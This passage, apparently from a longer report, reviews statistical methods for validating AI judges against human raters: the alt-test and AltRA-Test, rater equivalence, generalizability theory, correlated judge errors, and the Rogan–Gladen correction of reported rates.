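Judges that passed with 300 items usually needed only about 100. Each model's minimum, averaged over the datasets it passed, was between 70 and 150 items, except for one model at 225. These figures leave out judges that failed at 300 items, some of which might have passed with more.

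The alt-test and the AltRA-Test reached the same result in 68 of the 94 cases where both could be used. The two accepted similar numbers of judges, 42 and 44, but not always on the same tasks. For detecting irony, the AltRA-Test accepted nine of 11 judges and the alt-test accepted none. Without true labels, we can't tell which test was right.

### Random judges, groups and equivalence

The AltRA-Test's margin grows with human disagreement, so it can become too wide when human raters barely agree. In the simulations, a judge that labelled items at random never passed when human alpha was above 0.1. It passed 6% to 12% of the time when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and 62% to 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05.

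A larger sample would not stop a random judge from passing. If the judge uses each label as often as the humans do, it lowers the panel's alpha by two thirds, because only one of the three pairs of raters is still entirely human. At a human alpha of 0.12, the loss is 0.08, which is smaller than the margin of 0.088, so the random judge would pass with enough items. Above a human alpha of about 0.13, the loss exceeds the margin and the judge would fail. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2, which is reasonably far above that point, but some of their own datasets don't meet this requirement. On ratings of synthetic speech, human alpha was 0.05 and all seven judges passed with their best prompts.

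A judge can also pass overall while matching one group of people poorly. In a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, 123 people in 13 overlapping demographic groups labelled every item. Four models passed when the panels drew on everyone, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only among Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed in three groups. All of these failures were narrow, and even a good judge is more likely to fail at least one of 13 tests by chance than to fail a single test. The results therefore justify collecting more data from those groups but are not firm evidence of bias.

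Omar and colleagues also offer an equivalence version, which rejects judges that raise agreement too much. It needs far more items. With a slightly larger margin of 12.5%, a judge exactly as noisy as the humans passed only 7% of the time with 100 items and 52% with 300.

### Margins based on differences between humans

The Statistical Turing Test, which Jiaman He and colleagues proposed in 2025, is also an equivalence test. As Omar and colleagues describe it, researchers replace each human rater in turn with the judge and compare the average alpha of these mixed panels with that of the human panel. To set the margin, they measure alpha separately in two groups of people who labelled the same items, then multiply the difference between the two alphas by a factor they choose. Jiaman He and colleagues present several factors without recommending one.

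This margin depends on the difference between the two groups' alphas, which has little to do with the judge. If the alphas are 0.62 and 0.60 and the factor is 0.5, the judge may change agreement by at most 0.01. If the second group is careless and has an alpha of 0.40, the margin rises to 0.11.

On the chatbot safety data, the Statistical Turing Test accepted only two models. It rejected Gemma 3 12B, the one model that had passed in every demographic group, because Gemma might have raised agreement by more than the margin. The rejection is correct if the aim is to imitate human raters, but it would be a strange reason not to use Gemma to find the label that people share.

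Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, take their tolerance from the differences between pairs of raters. They tested 54 models as judges of 1,994 answers, each of which three people had compared with a reference answer. A model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 achieved this. The researchers then averaged each model's kappa with the three people and calculated

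z = (judge's kappa − mean human–human kappa) / standard deviation of the human–human kappas

They call a judge "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1. By this rule, 23 models were human-like and four were super-consistent.

The standard deviation comes from only three numbers, because three people form three pairs. If all three pairs had the same kappa, it would be zero, and a judge would have to match that kappa exactly to count as human-like. One poor rater widens the range that counts as human-like. Suppose two good raters have a kappa of 0.85 with each other and 0.60 with a poor one. The mean is 0.68 and the standard deviation is 0.12, so a judge with an average kappa of 0.57 counts as human-like, although it agrees with people less than the poor rater does.

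The published z-scores also don't fit the stated human average of 0.801. A model with a kappa of 0.780 has a z-score of −0.04, so the average used to compute the scores must be about 0.78. The standard deviation appears to be just under 0.03. One of the models called human-like, gpt-oss-20b, has a kappa of 0.765 and a z-score of −0.58. With an average of 0.801, its z-score would be about −1.3 and it would no longer count as human-like.

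### How many people is a judge worth?

Resnick and colleagues proposed rater equivalence, a measure that needs no pass mark. It is the number of people whose combined verdict would score as well as the judge's. To find it, researchers simulate panels of one, two, three or more people from the available labels, score each panel's combined verdict against other human labels, and plot the average score against panel size as a power curve. The judge's own score is a horizontal line on the same graph, and the rater equivalence is the panel size at which the line crosses the curve. In one of their examples, the judge's rater equivalence is 1.96.

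The number of human raters a judge is worth is easy to use if one compares it with the number the judge would replace. A company that relies on one moderator needs a judge worth more than one person, and a hospital that uses panels of three needs a judge worth more than three.

The result depends on how the simulated panel combines its members' labels. In the earlier example, where each person errs on 10% of answers, a judge that scored 86% beat one person but not a majority of three. Suppose that half of the answers are faulty, and that the panel instead calls an answer faulty whenever any member does. Three people then score only 79%, and larger panels score even lower. No panel would beat the judge, so the judge would seem to be worth an unlimited number of people. Resnick and colleagues therefore provide a method for combining labels, which they prove is optimal when the score is cross-entropy.

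Large values are also imprecise, because the power curve flattens as the panel grows. In the same example, a panel of five people scores 89.3% and an infinitely large panel scores 90%. A judge whose score is known only to within a percentage point could therefore be equivalent to anywhere from four people to forty.

Weak raters inflate the number too, but researchers can limit this by using different people for the two roles. In a course, panels of students could form the power curve while the professor's grades serve as the reference. Researchers could then report that the evaluator is worth three students when judged against the professor's grades, which is much clearer than saying it is worth three raters.

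### Thresholds from essay scoring

Many studies of automated essay scoring have adopted fixed thresholds that David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer of the Educational Testing Service published in 2012. The quadratic weighted kappa and the correlation between the system's scores and human scores should each be at least 0.70, and neither should be more than 0.10 below its value between human raters. The system's average score should also be within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

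When human raters are unreliable, the two agreement rules err in opposite directions. In Loukina and colleagues' simulation, even the poor systems met the 0.10 rule, because their correlation with a human was only 0.08 below the correlation between humans. They failed the 0.70 rule, but so did the medium-quality systems, at 0.69. With even noisier raters, a perfect system would fail it too. A fixed minimum therefore protects against approving a bad judge on the basis of unreliable human scores, but it can also reject good judges.

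### What weak raters do to each test

To compare the methods, we again assume that half of all answers are faulty and that all errors are independent. The table gives, for each method, the highest error rate at which a judge would still pass with unlimited data.

| Rule | Three raters who each err on 10% | Three raters who each err on 20% |
|---|---|---|
| **Alt-test, ε = 0.2** | 35% | 50% (a coin toss) |
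| **Alt-test, ε = 0.1** | 22.5% | 37% |
| **AltRA-Test, 10% margin** | 13% | 28% |
| **Worth at least one rater** | 10% | 20% |
| **Kappa of at least 0.70** | 6% | No judge passes |

The alt-test is so lenient here because many comparisons end in ties. Leaving out one of three raters leaves two, and if those two disagree, the judge and the rater left out each match one of them. The judge's deficit in the test is therefore smaller than the difference in error rates:

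deficit = (judge's error rate − rater's error rate) × (1 − 2 × rater's error rate)

For a coin toss and raters who err on 20% of answers, this is 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, which is within an ε of 0.2. More raters would reduce the number of ties and make the test stricter. A smaller sample would also make it harder for such judges to pass, but it is unwise to rely on having too little data. Calderon and colleagues' advice to use an ε of 0.1 or less with unreliable raters is therefore essential, although even then a judge that errs on a third of answers could pass against raters who err on 20%.

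The table omits the Statistical Turing Test and the z-score rule because their margins would be close to zero if all raters were equally good. Both become lenient only when some raters are worse than others.

None of these margins separates missed faults from false alarms, a distinction that matters most for an overseer. If the truth is known for a set of test cases, a team can set a margin for sensitivity instead. Suppose that human reviewers catch 90% of violations and the team will accept an overseer that catches at least 85%. If the overseer is as good as the reviewers but misses different violations than they do, the team would need about 450 known violations for an 80% chance of showing that it falls within the margin. That is far more than the 100 items that usually suffice for the AltRA-Test.

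## How much of a score comes from the judge?

The tests in the previous section check one judge, with one prompt, on one set of items. The scores might have been different with another judge, prompt or set of items, and an agreement figure doesn't show by how much. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each of these sources. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, and recent papers on automated judges mostly follow Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook, *Generalizability Theory*.

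### Variance components

The object of measurement is whatever the scores are meant to tell apart, such as students, answers or chatbots. Other things that vary, such as raters, prompts and test questions, are called facets. The variance that a facet contributes to the scores is its variance component. Interactions also contribute variance, for example when one rater particularly likes one answer.

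Suppose that three raters each score the same 100 responses, and that the scores have these components:

| Source | Variance | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Responses** | 1.0 | Some responses get higher scores than others on average |
| **Rater severity** | 0.2 | Some raters give lower scores to everything |
| **Interaction and error** | 0.8 | Raters rank the responses differently or score them inconsistently |

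Severity matters for a pass mark but not for a ranking, as with the judge that marked every essay one point too low. The relative coefficient is meant for rankings, so it leaves severity out. For a single rater, it is 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.8) = 0.56. The absolute coefficient is meant for pass marks, so it includes severity and is lower, at 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.50.

Averaging three raters divides both kinds of error by three. The relative coefficient rises to 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.27) = 0.79 and the absolute coefficient to 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.33) = 0.75. In this simple design, the relative coefficient equals the "consistency" intraclass correlation in the UW Health study, and the Spearman–Brown formula predicts how it grows with more raters.

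In the theory, a generalizability study, or G study, estimates the components, usually by analysis of variance. In the example, the residual mean square would be about 0.8. Because three raters scored each response, the mean square for responses would be about 0.8 + 3 × 1.0 = 3.8. Subtracting 0.8 and dividing by three gives the response component of 1.0. A decision study, or D study, then uses the components to predict how reliable a different design would be. In the example, it would predict that four raters are enough to bring both coefficients to at least 0.80.

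Researchers also have to decide whether each facet is random or fixed. Raters are a random facet if the conclusion should hold for other raters like them, and a fixed facet if it concerns only the raters in the study.

### One essay or a student's writing

Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, show how much this decision can matter. Thirty American college students of Chinese each wrote two stories and two emails. Two trained human raters and seven language models, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.0, scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. The stories had these components:

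| Source | Human raters | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Student** | 0.286 | 0.345 |
| **Student by task** | 0.093 | 0.130 |
| **Student by rater** | 0.059 | 0.094 |
| **Student by task by rater, plus error** | 0.068 | 0.311 |
| **Coefficient for one rater, with the task fixed** | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| **Coefficient for one rater, with the task random** | 0.57 | 0.39 |

The usual correlation between two raters treats the task as fixed. If a student does unusually well on one story, that story really is better, so the student-by-task variance counts as signal. For human raters, the coefficient is (0.286 + 0.093) / 0.506 = 0.75. But an examiner usually wants to know how well the student writes in general. The student-by-task variance then counts as error, and the coefficient for the same scores falls to 0.286 / 0.506 = 0.57.

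The models differed less than the humans in average severity on the stories (0.036 against 0.091), but they disagreed much more about which texts were better. If each student wrote two stories and two emails and two raters scored everything, the coefficient would be 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for models. These figures are rough, since there were only 30 students and two human raters, and the models are now old. The method is more useful than the numbers because it shows whether a testing programme should pay for more raters or set more tasks. For example, with one human rater, students would need to write four texts of each type to reach 0.80, but with two human raters, two texts of each type would be enough.

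### The single-judge ceiling

When people use a judge to compare chatbots, the object of measurement is the system and not the single answer. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, worked out what this means for benchmarks. Let V(s) be the variance between systems, V(si) the system-by-item variance, V(sj) the system-by-judge variance, V(sij) the three-way interaction, and V(e) the random variation between runs. With I items, J judges and R runs per judge,

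error = V(si)/I + V(sj)/J + V(sij)/(I × J) + V(e)/(I × J × R)

reliability = V(s) / (V(s) + error)

If there is only one judge and the number of items grows without limit, every part of the error shrinks to zero except V(sj). Reliability therefore approaches

ceiling = V(s) / (V(s) + V(sj))

V(sj) arises when a judge consistently favors particular systems, for example because of how one chatbot formats its answers. That preference applies to every item, so adding items gives a more precise estimate of it but doesn't cancel it out. Only adding judges with different preferences can cancel it out.

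Anand had nine judges score 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) from 0 to 5, three times each, on questions from several benchmarks. With one judge and 30 questions, reliability on MT-Bench was 0.463. Adding questions could raise it to at most 0.600, and the published variance components imply that 300 questions would give only about 0.58.

A benchmark needs enough items as well as enough judges, although Anand advises adding judges before adding items and writes that items saturate but judges do not. Under the same formula, a fixed number of items limits the reliability that more judges can give. With 30 MT-Bench questions, even an unlimited number of judges would give a reliability of only about 0.82, because V(si)/30 would remain. This is partly why a reliability of 0.80 would take 25 judges.

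The ceiling also depends on which judges count as acceptable. The nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an old one, and a duplicate of another judge served through a different provider. Anand considers the six current models a more realistic choice.

| Source of questions | Ceiling with nine judges | Ceiling with six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| **MT-Bench** | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| **AlpacaEval 2** | 0.706 | 0.829 |
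| **Arena-Hard** | 0.792 | 0.918 |
| **Questions chosen to separate systems** | 0.746 | 0.929 |

Anand concludes that one current judge cannot reach the conventional 0.80 on MT-Bench, however many questions are used. That conclusion is too precise, because the estimated ceiling of 0.798 has a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.87. The evidence better supports the claims that a ceiling exists and that the choice of judges can change it substantially.

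The scoring instructions can also change the ceiling. Anand first used a generic rubric for all the benchmarks, then repeated the MT-Bench test with that benchmark's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers. With the same systems, questions and eight judges, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798. The match with the six-judge figure is a coincidence. The number of judges needed to reach 0.80 with 30 questions fell from 18 to three.

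The ceiling was higher still, at 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000), when judges chose between two answers. In this experiment, four judges compared each system's answers with those of one baseline model, in both orders. Anand dropped incomplete data, which left 11 systems. The change of format may not explain the whole rise, because the judges and systems also differed from those in the main study.

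The problem in the comparisons was answer order. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. That difference is larger than the median improvement of 7.0 points in 53 published comparisons of win rates. When the system's answer always came first, the ceiling was still 0.996. A bias that all the judges share doesn't make them disagree, so the coefficient can't detect it.

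### When the ceiling matters

If a team claims only that its judge gives system A higher scores than system B, other judges' preferences are irrelevant. The judge is then a fixed facet, and V(sj) is part of what the team wants to measure. But if the team claims that A is better than B, the result should hold with another reasonable judge, and V(sj) is error even if the team always uses the same judge.

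The coefficient also depends on the systems in the study, much as kappa depends on prevalence. Separating a very good chatbot from a very bad one is easier than separating two good ones. In Anand's main study, part of the variance between systems came from the three prompt configurations. When Anand treated the 14 models as the objects of measurement instead, the nine-judge ceiling on MT-Bench fell from 0.600 to 0.404.

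Anand therefore prefers to report the minimum detectable difference, which doesn't include V(s):

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error)

For one judge and 30 MT-Bench questions, this threshold is 0.63 points on the five-point scale. With the benchmark's full 80 questions, it is 0.54. Anand found 17 published improvements on MT-Bench, all smaller than 0.54, with a median of 0.17 points after conversion to the same scale. Some may be real differences according to the judge the researchers used, but the data can't show that another judge would agree. These thresholds come from the generic rubric and all nine judges. MT-Bench's own instructions lowered the 30-question threshold from 0.61 to 0.56 in the matched comparison, which is still far above the median improvement.

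### Repeated calls are not extra raters

Averaging several runs of one judge is cheap, but it reduces only the random variation between runs. Suppose the 0.8 for interaction and error in the first example consists of 0.6 for lasting preferences and 0.2 for random variation. Three different judges would give a relative coefficient of 0.79, as before. One judge run three times would give 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.07) = 0.60.

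Treating the three runs as three raters would give a much higher coefficient, (1.0 + 0.6) / (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.07) = 0.96. The judge's lasting preferences would be the same in every run, so they would look like real differences between the responses. For the same reason, the seven runs of one judge in the UW Health study are not equivalent to a panel of seven physicians, whose lasting preferences can differ.

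A technical fault can make the runs look even more consistent. Anand sent requests to the judges through a service that stored replies and returned them when it received the same request again. At first, 99.8% of the repeated scores were exact copies, so the estimated variation between runs was zero. Anand noticed the fault because the copies had the same response identifiers.

Running the same judge model through another provider adds little disagreement. In Anand's data, two copies of one judge on different providers disagreed only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as different current models did.

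Different models are better, but they often make the same mistakes. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of n judges, their votes are worth about as much as

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

votes from independent judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used judges to check labels for online products, had 21 combinations of model and prompt with an average correlation of 0.36. They were worth 21 / (1 + 20 × 0.36) = 2.6 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1 / 0.36 = 2.8. The panel still did better than any single judge, but most of its members added very little.

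In SynthAVE, judges' errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family helped more than adding a new prompt for an existing model. Anand also found that five open-weight judges disagreed about twice as much across families as within them. Model family should therefore be a separate facet when a panel includes several models from one developer. Otherwise, six models from two companies may look like six independent judges.

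*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that, because of these correlations, its ten judges provided as much information as 3.51 independent ones. When the judges voted on 100 pairs of answers, ignoring the correlations and treating all 1,000 votes as independent could lead to a different statistical conclusion from treating each pair as one observation.

### Prompt wording as a facet

A judge's scores can also depend on the wording of its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats wordings as a random facet, because the ones in a study represent many others with the same meaning. Judge models are a fixed facet, because researchers usually choose them deliberately.

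Messing applied this approach to AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether chatbots give unsafe answers. Three judges rated 141 answers using five wordings. The table shows the largest sources of uncertainty in the average safety score, along with the wording.

| Source | Share of variance in the average score |
|---|---|
| **Judge** | 43.8% |
| **Items within a hazard category** | 20.8% |
| **Item by judge** | 16.7% |
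| **Wording by judge** | 12.4% |
| **Wording** | Less than 0.5% |

The 12.4% means that a new wording changed different judges' scores in different ways, and these changes largely cancelled out across the panel. Wording matters more for a team with only one judge, because no other judges' scores would offset the change.

The D study compared 360 designs. The simplest used one judge and one wording, with no repeated runs. Using three judges and three wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using all five wordings and eight runs per judge would cut it by only about another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

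Ignoring these facets can make a larger study more misleading. Messing took votes from Chatbot Arena and calculated 95% confidence intervals from one judge with one wording. The intervals were reasonably accurate with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time. The extra data narrowed the interval around one judge's answer without bringing that answer any closer to the average.

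The size of a wording component depends on which wordings the researchers allow. In another test, Messing varied the instructions for models that answered multiple-choice questions. Wording and its interactions contributed 2.7% of the variance in average accuracy. Messing had excluded a fifth wording, which didn't ask for a letter as the answer, because many replies to it were cut off. Including it and counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. Excluding it is sensible if nobody would use it in practice, but the 2.7% then applies only to carefully written prompts.

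Testing several wordings of a request can also reveal problems in a judge that always gives the same score when the wording is unchanged. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated such a judge. Repeated runs would give it a coefficient of 1.00, but trying three wordings on 210 responses gave an average of 0.87, because the wording shifted its scores. Three wordings are too few for a precise estimate, because the middle 90% of the simulated studies gave coefficients from 0.67 to 0.99.

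### Humans and models as separate groups

If researchers put human and model raters into one facet, they assume that the raters are interchangeable members of one population, which is usually the claim the study is supposed to test.

It would also make the measure of a good response depend mostly on the larger group. In a simple design, the estimated variance between responses is the average covariance over all pairs of raters. Two humans and seven models form 36 pairs, of which 21 contain two models, 14 contain one of each and only one contains two humans. If the models all gave long essays higher scores, much of that preference would count as true quality, and the humans' disagreement would count mostly as error.

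The solution is to make rater type a fixed facet with two levels, human and model, and to treat the individual raters within each type as random. The analysis then estimates two underlying scores for each student. One is the average that the student would get from an unlimited number of similar human raters, over many tasks, and the other is the same average for models. The correlation between the two is

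correlation = covariance of the underlying scores / √(human variance × model variance)

For example, if the variances are 1.0 for humans and 0.8 for models and the covariance is 0.6, the correlation is 0.6 / √0.8 = 0.67. More models would make the average model score steadier, but its correlation with the underlying human score would never exceed 0.67. A low correlation therefore means that the models measure something different from the humans, rather than that their scores contain random noise. The correlation provides evidence about validity that neither group's reliability can. A high correlation would show only that the models measure what the humans measure, including any biases they share.

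Song and colleagues used this design to study scores that combine human and model ratings. One human and two models gave more reliable scores than three models. But for emails, adding a second model to a panel of one human and one model made the scores less reliable, because it reduced the human's weight in the average from a half to a third. These results help with choosing a mixed panel, but they don't show whether humans and models were measuring the same thing. That would require the correlation between the humans' and models' underlying scores, which the paper doesn't report.

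The paper does report the covariances needed for a similar comparison between the two kinds of task. Students' underlying scores for stories and emails had a correlation of 0.302 / √(0.286 × 0.504) = 0.80 in the human ratings and 0.81 in the model ratings. In both sets of ratings, good story writers tended to write good emails. But this could be true even if the two sets differed on which students were the good writers.

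Researchers can also look for evidence outside the essay scores. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) recommends correlating machine scores with students' results on other sections of the test, and comparing these correlations with those for human scores.

### A coefficient that described the items

Some reliability coefficients need only one judge and one run, so they are easy to report. Zhu tested whether they measure anything about the judge, using 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten facts. Zhu built the answers from known facts, so the correct verdict for every checklist entry was certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided which of the listed facts each answer contained. Its replies were usable for 180 answers, and 4.72% of its verdicts on these were wrong.

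Zhu calculated KR-20, a coefficient from 1937 that measures whether answers that satisfy one checklist entry also tend to satisfy the others. For K entries,

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of p(1 − p) / variance of total scores)

where p is the share of answers that satisfy an entry. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. Someone who read 0.522 as the judge's reliability would have called it mediocre, but a judge that never made a mistake would have got almost the same result.

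KR-20 has no term for the judge, so the judge's errors are mixed with differences between the answers. In simulations, Zhu kept the error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers varied in quality. KR-20 was 0.01 when every answer had the same chance of including each fact, and 0.68 when some answers included far more facts than others. A judge with 20% errors could get about the same KR-20 as one with 10% errors if the answers it graded varied more.

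The near-identical results were partly luck. If the judge's errors had been independent of each other, KR-20 would have fallen to about 0.47, but they were concentrated in certain answers and questions, which raised it again. KR-20 is a poor measure of how good a judge is because it can rise when the judge repeats its mistakes.

Other statistics that need only one run had similar problems. The table gives results for a pass mark of five facts out of ten.

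| Statistic | Judge's verdicts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| **KR-20** | 0.522 | 0.523 |
| **Dependability index** | 0.600 | 0.543 |
| **Livingston–Lewis accuracy** | 0.812 | 0.781 |
| **Share of correct pass or fail decisions** | 0.928 | 1.000 |

The dependability index comes from generalizability theory and compares squared distances from the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates how often the result matches what a much longer checklist would give. Both statistics are legitimate, but they treat the ten facts as a sample from a larger set, so even perfect marking can't bring them to 1. Here both are slightly higher for the judge than for an evaluator that makes no mistakes.

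The last row describes the judge but requires correct labels. It also leaves out the 30 answers for which the judge's reply was unusable. If those count as wrong, accuracy falls from 0.928 to 0.795.

Zhu recommends calculating each coefficient on correct labels too, and reporting the judge's errors separately. In this test, the judge accepted 10.4% of the missing facts and rejected only 0.1% of those present. A team that used it to decide which answers pass would therefore pass too many, and none of the three coefficients would have shown this.

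Varying the prompt doesn't fully solve the problem, because a reliability coefficient still depends on how much the items differ. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave seven judges prompts with small changes, such as typos, extra line breaks and synonyms. They estimated how much of the variance in each judge's scores reflected real differences in quality, and took a value below 0.7 as a sign that the model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge".

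Zhu objects that the items help determine this value, and Choi and colleagues' results support the objection. When judges rated whether dialogue replies were understandable, all seven scored between 0.34 and 0.53, although most passed on other qualities of the same replies. The rating scale matters too. GPT-4o scored 0.57 when judging how natural the replies were on a three-point scale, but 0.95 on a five-point scale. Two extra points on the scale are unlikely to have given the model a fundamental capability it had lacked.

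### Reliable judges can be wrong together

Suppose nine programs score essays by counting words. They would always agree, so their generalizability coefficient would be 1, regardless of the essays' content. The coefficient counts anything the raters agree on as signal, including a shared mistake.

Real judges also make mistakes together. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges gave the wrong label to 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. About half of these mistakes came from overusing the label "contradiction", and some of the reference labels may have been wrong. A G study of the judges' verdicts alone would have counted all 51 items as perfect agreement.

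Anand found a similar gap between reliability and validity on SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries that human experts had scored. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but Kendall's tau between the judges' ranking of the 16 systems and the experts' ranking rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. The larger panel was no better at finding the experts' three favourite systems. Across all the designs, the judges found 23% to 32% of them, when random choice would have found 19%.

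On reliability alone, the models would have seemed better than the experts, who disagreed about three to five times as much relative to the differences between systems. Noise in the experts' scores may explain part of the weak match. But judges can also be consistent because they reward something irrelevant. In Anand's main study, answer length explained 13% to 17% of the variance between systems on the public benchmarks. Longer answers may sometimes be better, but to the extent that the judges rewarded length itself, they increased V(s) and made the scores look more reliable.

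In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) compared judges' ratings with student learning, which matters more than expert opinion. Sixteen models rated the teaching in transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons that human experts had already rated. The researchers also had estimates of how much each teacher's students had learned over the year, compared with what the students' earlier results predicted.

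The models' ratings were more closely related to each other than to the experts' ratings. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the experts watched videos and the models only read transcripts. But models that matched the experts better did not match the students' progress better, and some of their ratings were negatively related to it. When Hardy and Kim kept only the ratings on which three models agreed, the match with students' progress often got worse.

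They also applied generalizability theory to the errors instead of the scores. They defined the error of each rating as the squared difference between the model's standardized score and the standardized estimate of student progress. They then estimated how much of the variation in these errors came from the model, the prompt, the aspect of teaching and the transcript. The choice of model accounted for about 7% of the variation and the choice of prompt for about 2%, although the estimate for prompts was very uncertain. Differences in how particular models responded to particular transcripts accounted for much more.

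Some of the error would remain even with an excellent judge, because estimates of student progress are noisy and a transcript leaves out much of what happens in a classroom. But the analysis compared the models' scores with an outside measure rather than with each other, so it could detect mistakes that the models shared.

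## Can an evaluator match human agreement and still mislead?

In the earlier example from Resnick and colleagues, the human labels are 90% accurate and the judge matches 90% of them. The judge could be right on anywhere from 80% to 100% of items, depending on how many of the humans' mistakes it shares. No agreement statistic can distinguish the best case from the worst, because both can produce the same table of human and judge labels.

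Two automated judges can agree with humans about equally often and still differ greatly in how often they pick the correct answer. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B matched 84.1% of the human preferences in MT-Bench and Claude Opus 4.6 matched 84.8%. On JudgeBench, where the labels mark which answer is objectively correct, Llama scored 66.4% and Claude scored 95.6%. JudgeBench asks different questions, so these results don't prove that Llama was wrong more often on MT-Bench. But a team that compared the two models only by human agreement would have seen almost no difference between them.

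Judges also share mistakes with each other, though it is hard to tell how many. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs of responses. A majority vote would have been right on about 98% if their errors had been independent, but it was right on 93.3%. The judges made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong on 8% of pairs would both be wrong on about 5% instead of 0.6%, so the second judge would be right on only about three in eight of the pairs the first got wrong.

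Wrong reference labels could produce the same pattern, because good judges would all disagree with a wrong label. The researchers flipped up to 10% of the labels at random and found that error correlations hardly changed, but they report this check for ten weaker judges that erred on more than a third of pairs. A few wrong labels matter much more for judges that seem to err on only 8%. If 5% of the labels were wrong, such judges would appear to err together about 7.5 times as often as expected, even if their mistakes were independent. The three judges may therefore share a blind spot, or they may be more accurate than they appear because some of the labels are wrong.

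### The direction of the errors

When a judge compares two systems, the direction of its errors matters more than their number. Suppose humans prefer system A in 50 of 100 comparisons and system B in the rest.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **B's wins that the judge gives to A** | 10 | 10 |
| **A's wins that the judge gives to B** | 0 | 10 |
| **Agreement with humans** | 90% | 80% |
| **A's win rate according to the judge** | 60% | 50% |

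Judge 1 agrees with humans more often but reports a clear win for A where there is none. Judge 2 makes twice as many errors, but they cancel out in the win rate. Agreement depends on the total number of errors, while the win rate depends on the difference between the number favoring A and the number favoring B. More comparisons would only make judge 1's wrong answer look more certain.

Automated evaluators' errors are often biased in one direction. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that judge models tend to give positive verdicts when uncertain. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a bias that depends on which model is being evaluated. They used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for grading other models. Each model used as a judge overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated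 stronger ones.

An automated judge rewards a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, and it can't reward a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. On one leaderboard, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with about 33% expected from random choice.

Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly, a weaker model 60% and a stronger model 90%. Suppose also that a better model always gets right whatever a worse one gets right. The judge and the weaker model are both wrong on 20% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 12%, so the weaker model scores 60 + 12 = 72%. The judge and the stronger model are both right on 80% and give the same wrong answer on 6%, so the stronger model scores 80 + 6 = 86%. The measured gap between the two models is therefore 14 points instead of 30.

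The ranking of models can change too. If a model from the judge's own company were right on 60% of questions but shared 90% of its wrong answers with the judge, it would score 78%. An unrelated model that was right on 65% and shared half of its wrong answers with the judge would score 75%. Giving the judge a verified answer key would remove this bias. Where no key exists, Kim and colleagues advise checking each combination of judge and model against true answers.

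### Correcting a rate with human labels

Developers also use judges to estimate how often something happens, such as how many of a chatbot's answers are harmful. The earlier judge, with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, would flag 5.9% of answers as harmful when only 1% are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that such raw rates are too high when the true rate is low and too low when it is high. This judge's false positives and false negatives cancel out only when the true rate is 50%.

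If we know the judge's sensitivity and specificity, we can undo the bias with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

corrected rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here the formula gives (0.059 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90 = 1%. In practice, researchers estimate the two error rates from a sample that humans have labelled, and the confidence interval has to account for the uncertainty in those estimates. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 200 human labels. Their corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw rate almost never contained it.

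When the true rate is low, small errors in the specificity estimate change the corrected rate a lot. If the estimate from the human sample were 96% instead of 95%, the corrected rate would be 2.1%. At 94%, it would be slightly below zero. To estimate a true rate of 1% to within half a percentage point, a team would need about 9,000 human labels for the correction, even if the judge labelled an unlimited number of answers. Without the judge, the team could get the same precision from human labels on about 1,500 random answers.

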